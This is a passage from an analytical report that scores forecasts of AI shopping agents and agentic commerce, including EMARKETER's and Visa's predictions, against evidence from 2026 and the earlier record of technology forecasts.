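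Some professionals don't judge forecasts mainly by accuracy. Vanston, in *Better Forecasts*, argues that a forecast's value depends on whether it leads to better decisions, and that the best forecasts often turn out wrong because people act to prevent what they predict. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise treats accuracy as desirable but not always necessary. Gates's 1995 memo supports this view, since Microsoft's response helped keep his warning from coming true. But the argument can excuse almost any wrong forecast, so it is convincing only when someone can identify the decision that changed the outcome. Nobody has done that for voice search or the metaverse.

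Funk thinks accountability would improve public forecasts. He argues that companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Intel probably forecast better than magazines because investors punish bad choices. But he already knew these companies had succeeded, and Microsoft's chief executive gave the iPhone "no chance". His other explanation for Technology Review's record is stronger. The magazine's editors consulted university researchers, who naturally thought of research fields such as "glycomics" and "metabolomics" before products such as the tablet computer.

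Incentives explain over-optimistic forecasts better than underestimates. People selling speakers, headsets or chatbots gain when buyers expect a boom, but analysts had no obvious reason to want Android or the internet to look small. Participants in the 2022 tournament knew that the organisers would score them, yet superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in 2025.

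## Forecasts of economies run through AI agents, read against the record

Forecasters expect software to do much of people's buying, as others did in the 1990s. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that some analysts expect agentic commerce to be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, while others expect a tiny fraction of that. Much of the difference comes from what each forecaster counts.

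### What counts as a sale made by AI

In one of the more precise forecasts, *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026), the analyst firm EMARKETER puts "AI-driven commerce" in the United States at under $50 billion in 2026, about 3% of online sales, and at nearly $300 billion, or 15%, by 2030. These sales would have to grow about sixfold, or 57% a year for four years.

The forecast depends on what "AI-driven" covers. A shopper might ask a chatbot for advice and then buy in the usual way, talk to a shop's own assistant, or tell an agent to choose the product and pay for it. Only the last is how the designers of the 1990s imagined people would use agents.

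Other companies use much looser definitions. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, forecast $75.8 billion of AI-driven sales for Cyber Week, the shopping period around Thanksgiving, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counted $48.6 billion for all online purchases by Americans from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Salesforce must have included other countries or more days, but its figure for one week is still larger than EMARKETER's for a year. Mastercard (2026) cites research that agents could "influence" 55% of Australian consumer transactions by 2030. Forrester used the same word in a 2000 forecast of offline sales, which nobody could check either.

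Estimates of what has already happened vary just as much. The table combines figures from Hobart-Williams, EMARKETER and Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

| Measure in 2026 | Level | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who have used AI for a shopping task | 54% | Wahba |
| AI-driven share of US online sales | About 3% | EMARKETER |
| AI assistants' share of visits to retailers' websites | Under 1% | Wahba, from the consultants Bain |
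| Agents' share of online purchases worldwide | 0.4% | Hobart-Williams, from research cited by Mastercard |
| Agents' share of the value of those purchases | 0.2% | The same |

Adobe found that on Cyber Monday, a visit through a link from an AI service brought a shop 103% more revenue than other visits. If assistants supply 1% of visits, which is more than Bain's figure, and each visit is worth roughly twice as much as usual, they account for about 2% of sales. Links from assistants therefore probably don't explain all of EMARKETER's 3%. Shops' own assistants could supply the rest. Wahba cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's assistant brought in $12 billion of extra sales in 2025.

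Nobody seems to have a good count of purchases that people fully delegate to AI agents. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) found rapid growth in four preconditions for an economy run through agents: AI investment, business adoption, robots and electricity use. They acknowledge that they did not directly measure how much people delegate to agents.

### What scholars expect

Academic forecasts are mostly about how an agent economy would be organised. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which every consumer has an assistant agent, every business has a service agent, and the two deal with each other directly. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, which sells agents, see two possible structures. In "agentic walled gardens", a few companies decide which agents may deal with each other, much as app stores control apps now.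 In an open "web of agents", any agent can trade with any other.

They don't say which is more likely, but they expect agents built to work with one another to eventually replace today's agents, which either serve one company, like Amazon's assistant, or click through websites as a person would.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes firms. It argues that AI agents could find prices, negotiate and check that the other side keeps its promises, all very cheaply. Malone and colleagues made a similar argument about computers in 1986. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, are more careful than the 1990s forecasters of friction-free markets. They warn that agents may also flood markets with requests and that sellers may make prices harder to compare, and they leave open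 the overall effect on welfare.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, make the boldest claim in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They call the emergence of a new economic layer of agents "inevitable" and expect it, unless policy changes, to arise by accident and to be "permeable", meaning that trouble among agents could spread to the rest of the economy. No one can score a claim of inevitability without a date. By contrast, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats the outcome as a design choice, so it is more a call for better rules than a forecast.

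### Visa's forecast for 2026

On 18 December 2025, Visa (2025) announced that its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents, and predicted that 2025 would be "the final year consumers shop and checkout alone". Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because nearly everyone still checked out alone in 2026.

The trade press reported two testable versions of Visa's forecast. Digital Transactions' *Visa Predicts Agentic Commerce Will Be Mainstream in 2026* reported that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. Digital Commerce 360's *Visa signals AI checkout could soon go mainstream* (2025) reported that agents would complete millions of purchases. If 200,000 enthusiasts each let an agent buy ten things, the two million purchases would meet the second version but not the first.

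By September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was saying that people were using AI to shop but not yet to pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). In October he told investors that agent commerce would remain "very small" compared with Visa's whole business over the next four quarters.

That remark does not settle the forecast, because five million purchases by agents would be about 0.002% of the 281 billion transactions Visa handled in its latest financial year. The 0.4% that Mastercard cites supports the forecast. People make well over 10 billion online purchases a year, so agents would have had a part in at least 40 million, though some of those buyers may have completed the purchase themselves. Visa did not disclose how many of its transactions came from agents. Its forecast rested on a few hundred trial purchases,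 which showed that the payments worked but not that shoppers wanted them.

### Shoppers, shops and agents in late 2026

In November, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models from 12 laboratories. Each model tried 15 shopping tasks, such as helping someone who wants a television but has not mentioned their budget or games console, three times each. The model had to find out every requirement through conversation and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. The models passed 57.2% of the attempts. The best model passed 37 of its 45 attempts and the worst passed 13. A model passed the same task on all three tries only 34.2% of the time.

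More than half of the failed attempts, about 23% of all attempts, still ended in a purchase. Some of these purchases may have been good, because a model also failed if it bought the right television without asking enough questions. Visa has not yet tested checkout or payment, and it gains if shoppers conclude that agents need a trusted payment company.

The same interest affects the most quoted figure on trust. Visa's *Consumer Trust is Accelerating the Path to Agentic Commerce* describes a May 2026 Harris Poll of 2,065 US consumers, in which 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. But 61% said they would trust Visa to manage such payments (Bacudo, 2026, *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*). Naming Visa raised the figure by 38 points, so 23% is a poor guide to how many people will refuse a product from a brand they know. Stoll also thought in 1995 that the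 lack of a trustworthy way to pay would hold back online shopping, and banks and shops solved that problem within a few years.

Retailers differ in how much access they give outside AI agents. Amazon blocks them while building its own, and the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Walmart sells through Google's Gemini assistant, but Walmart's own agent takes over the basket once a shopper picks a Walmart product. Agents have also run into errors at eBay, Delta Airlines, Yelp and Pizza Hut, according to Mousicos's *Agentic AI* (2026).

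The newest agents come from very large companies. Meta released Muse in September, and Mousicos reports that within a month it made 72% of daily AI agent requests in data from the security firm HUMAN. About 84% of these requests went to product and search pages, so the agents mostly looked things up. In November OpenAI launched a "Wallet" that connects agents to Visa, Mastercard and American Express and lets them pay within limits the customer sets.

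### Incumbents

Agents clearly threaten advertising, which pays for most of the consumer web, because they have no use for banner ads. *Agentic Web* (2025) describes advertising as ill-suited to a world where software browses for people. If that argument is right, Google has the most to lose, and Amazon, which sells prominent places in its search results, will also suffer.

Past forecasts of this kind tended to ignore how the leading company would respond, and leading companies are already responding to AI agents. Google puts AI answers in its own search results and still sold more advert clicks in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon and Walmart have built their own agents. In July, Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said of trade through agents that "cards will prevail in that world", according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard’s Q2 2026 results outperform* (2026). Miebach has an interest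 in saying so, but OpenAI's Wallet supports the claim because it connects to the card networks instead of replacing them.

The record therefore suggests that Google, the card networks and the largest shops will keep their positions for longer than forecasts of disruption imply. This expectation deserves moderate confidence for the next two years and little after that, because Symbian still led the smartphone market three years after the iPhone went on sale but had almost disappeared four years later.

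Amazon is the hardest case to forecast. Blocking agents works if people want Amazon more than they want their agent, as iPhone owners wanted their phones more than any one app, but not if they let the agent shop elsewhere, as Nokia's customers switched to other phones. The evidence so far favors Amazon, since PYMNTS found that 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website. But most of those shoppers used AI only for advice, and Amazon loses little by blocking agents until people stop doing the buying themselves.

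### Timing

Forecasters have tended to expect new services too early when they depended on other companies' cooperation, and too late when people were already adopting them quickly. EMARKETER's forecast may combine both kinds. AI shopping advice is spreading fast and doesn't need shops' permission, but purchases completed by agents need shops, banks and payment networks to cooperate. If the pattern holds, AI advice will spread faster than predicted and completed purchases will come later.

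Adobe's figures show that even the trend is uncertain. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US shops from AI services were 91% higher than in 2025 and 1,373% higher than in 2024, which implies growth of about 670% from 2024 to 2025. In September, Adobe had expected a rise of 130% for the whole 2026 holiday season (Rijo, 2026, *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%*).

Sales from those visits grew faster than the visits did. An AI visit was worth 35% more than an ordinary one in 2025 and 103% more in 2026. If the value of an ordinary visit stayed the same, sales from AI visits grew 187% (1.91 × 2.03/1.35 ≈ 2.87). The table starts from EMARKETER's $50 billion and assumes that AI-driven sales grow the same way, with each year's growth rate a fixed fraction of the previous year's.

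| Each year's growth rate, as a fraction of the previous year's | AI-driven sales in 2030 |
|---|---|
| One-seventh, as with visits from 2025 to 2026 | $66 billion |
| Half | $196 billion |
| Three-fifths | $310 billion |
| Two-thirds | $438 billion |

EMARKETER's forecast is well inside the range, but the data don't show which row is right. Growth in online sales slowed more than Forrester expected in 2000, while Android's growth did not slow as Gartner expected in 2010. The figures also come from a single shopping day and cover only visits through links. People who click through from a chatbot have often already decided to buy, which makes them valuable visitors but doesn't prove that the chatbot created the sale.

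Most of the $300 billion in the forecast would probably be purchases that people would have made online anyway, and the most likely error in reading the forecast is to treat it as new spending. A 15% share also doesn't require other routes to shrink much. Paid search supplied 31.5% of revenue on Cyber Monday, and its share was 5% larger than a year earlier.

Researchers disagree about which purchases people will delegate first. In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at the music service Spotify expect delegation to work best when buyers can state exactly what they want, a program can check the result, and mistakes have minor consequences. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, while planning a honeymoon meets none. Shahidi and colleagues instead expect agents to catch on first in markets that already rely on human agents or matching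 websites, such as property, jobs and some investments, where mistakes have serious consequences.

The limited evidence fits the Spotify researchers' view better. In the research Mastercard cites, agents account for 0.4% of purchases but 0.2% of their value, so the average purchase through an agent is about half the usual size. Those figures don't cover job hunting, which involves no purchase. The older record also suggests that simple products will move to agents first, since plane tickets moved online long before cars and houses, though it is much more useful for predicting the order than the dates.

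### Concentration

Rothschild and colleagues argue that agents could in principle make platforms such as Amazon and Expedia unnecessary, because a buyer's agent could deal directly with every seller. They add that middlemen help people find sellers, check that those sellers are honest, and settle disputes.

One old argument for middlemen, from Bailey and Bakos, is that they save buyers and sellers many contacts. Agents weaken that argument, because the saving hardly matters if an agent can make a contact for almost nothing. But somebody still has to rank the sellers, and ranking gave the app stores and Google most of their power.

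Rothschild and colleagues also expect middlemen to compete fiercely because customers could easily switch between them. Google made the same argument about search for years while paying billions to be the default search engine. An assistant that remembers a person's sizes, tastes and past purchases would probably be harder to leave than a search engine.

Given this record, the forecast should shift towards walled gardens, with a few assistants handling most purchases. This adjustment deserves the most confidence, because powerful middlemen have nearly always emerged in markets that were forecast to have none. Shahidi and colleagues also argue that if companies offering agents turn out to need their own AI models, the market for agents will probably be as concentrated as the market for models.

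Agent traffic already looks concentrated in HUMAN's data. Muse's 72% share of requests would by itself put the market's concentration index at about 5,200 out of 10,000, compared with about 6,800 for smartphone operating systems in 2014. But a company that takes the lead within a month can lose it as quickly, and the data cover agents' requests to websites, not their purchases. It is reasonable to expect few winners, without knowing which companies they will be.

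The effect on sellers is much less certain. A few companies might control the assistants while thousands of shops sell through them, as happened with Android and phone makers. Or agents might send most buyers to the cheapest reliable seller, which would favour the largest shops, as in the model of Goldmanis and colleagues.

### Two forecasts rewritten

EMARKETER's and Visa's forecasts both become testable with a narrower measure and a named source.

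| | EMARKETER's forecast | Visa's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | AI-driven sales reach 15% of US online sales by 2030 | Millions of consumers use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season |
| New measure | Share of US online retail revenue from visits that began with a link from an AI service | Share of US adults who say that, in the past three months, an AI agent chose a product and paid for it without their approving the final order |
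| Threshold | 10% | 10% |
| Date | Cyber Monday, 2 December 2030 | December 2028 |
| Source | Adobe's Cyber Week release | A Harris Poll of at least 2,000 adults |
| Level in 2026 | Probably under 2% | Unknown, probably a few per cent at most |
| Suggested probability | 30% | 20% |

The threshold for EMARKETER's forecast is 10% because the new measure leaves out shops' own assistants. EMARKETER expects the AI-driven share to grow fivefold, which would take it from 2% to 10%. If total online sales keep growing at the 9.5% Adobe recorded this Cyber Monday, the share reaches 10% only if the growth rate of AI-driven sales each year is more than three-fifths of the previous year's. That could happen, but forecasters who assumed in 2000 that growth would slow this gradually were badly wrong. Adobe publishes shares of revenue for search and social media but only growth rates for AI visits, so the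 question needs a rule that voids it if Adobe has not published the AI share by the end of 2030.

Visa's forecast needed a higher threshold because a poll can't measure "millions" reliably. Three million is about 1% of American adults, or roughly 20 people in a sample of 2,000, so another 20 who misunderstood the question could double the result. At 10%, the sampling error is only about 1.3 points. The wording excludes automatic repeat orders of a product the customer chose, which shops offered long before AI agents. It also excludes purchases in which the agent fills the basket and the customer presses the buy button, though these may become the more popular kind.

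The probabilities are judgements, and someone who expects faster progress could reasonably double them. Visa could provide a much better test than any poll by publishing the number of agent payments on its network each year.

### The obstacles of the 1990s

Several problems that stopped the first shopping agents have gone.

| Obstacle for the first agents | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programmers had to write code for each shop's pages | Mostly gone, because AI models can read and click through ordinary websites |
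| Agents and shops did not share a vocabulary | Much smaller, because models understand ordinary language |
| Agents had no way to pay | Partly solved |
| Shops refused to serve them | Remains, at Amazon and others |
| People did not trust them | Remains, though it depends on the brand |
| Nobody knew who would pay for them | Remains |

Payment has changed most recently. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) gives two economic reasons why earlier systems failed: nobody earned money from maintaining the shared vocabularies, and the agents' contracts were not connected to payment networks. Mastercard introduced a payment programme for agents in 2025 and has since added a service for very small, frequent payments between machines. But the standards that let agents use other companies' software and talk to each other still had no built-in way to pay. Reputation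 is another weak point because a dishonest agent can start again under a new identity.

Engineers have removed most of the technical obstacles, and the remaining ones depend on other people's incentives. Retailers are split over AI agents much as shops were over BargainFinder in 1995. Amazon has the most to lose from easy comparison and keeps agents out, while Walmart and Target, which want a larger share of online sales, work with Google and OpenAI. Agents are therefore more likely to have somewhere to shop than they were in the 1990s, but they may not be able to compare the whole market.

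It is also unclear who will pay. Comparison sites ended up selling their top places to shops. Rothschild and colleagues think paid ranking is very likely wherever a central company matches buyers' agents with sellers. An agent may ignore banner adverts, but the company that owns it can still take money to favour a shop, and shoppers would find that harder to notice than an advert.

### Where the comparison may fail

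Agents may break with the earlier record because their ability is improving quickly. A shopping assistant built on an AI model improves whenever the model does, whereas BargainFinder improved only when somebody rewrote it. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament badly underestimated progress in AI. Some of the failures in Visa's test also reflect the use of cheaper models rather than the limits of the technology, since the five most expensive models passed 67.1% of their attempts and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. If the next models pass nearly every time, people may let agents make payments much sooner than surveys of today's shoppers suggest. But better models can't make Amazon open its site to agents, so they speed up only some of the forecast changes.

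Most earlier shifts began with a newcomer such as Netscape, Google or, in phones, Apple. This time several incumbents own the technology. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest in Visa's test. This is a reason to expect the largest technology companies to do even better than the record suggests. But Microsoft had its own phone software before the iPhone and still lost in phones. Google and Meta are also newcomers to retailing, and their success could come at Amazon's expense, so a forecast that "incumbents will win" needs to specify the market.

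The failure of voice shopping is also a weak precedent for shopping agents. Manic (2026) argues in *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping* that voice only replaced the keyboard, while an agent takes the buyer out of the process. Smart speakers made products harder to compare, whereas an agent can compare hundreds. Manic still calls agent commerce unproven, and the distinction matters only for people who let the agent decide, since for everyone else the agent is another way to type a question.

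Nothing since 1980 resembles a market in which most buyers and sellers are AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate ever faster, and compare this with the automated share trading that they link to the "flash crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They also cite experiments in which the more capable agent got its user a better deal, so people who can afford only a weak agent might pay more for the same goods. The closest precedent among the earlier cases is the collapse in watch prices at MIT's Kasbah trial, a tiny experiment that lasted one day.
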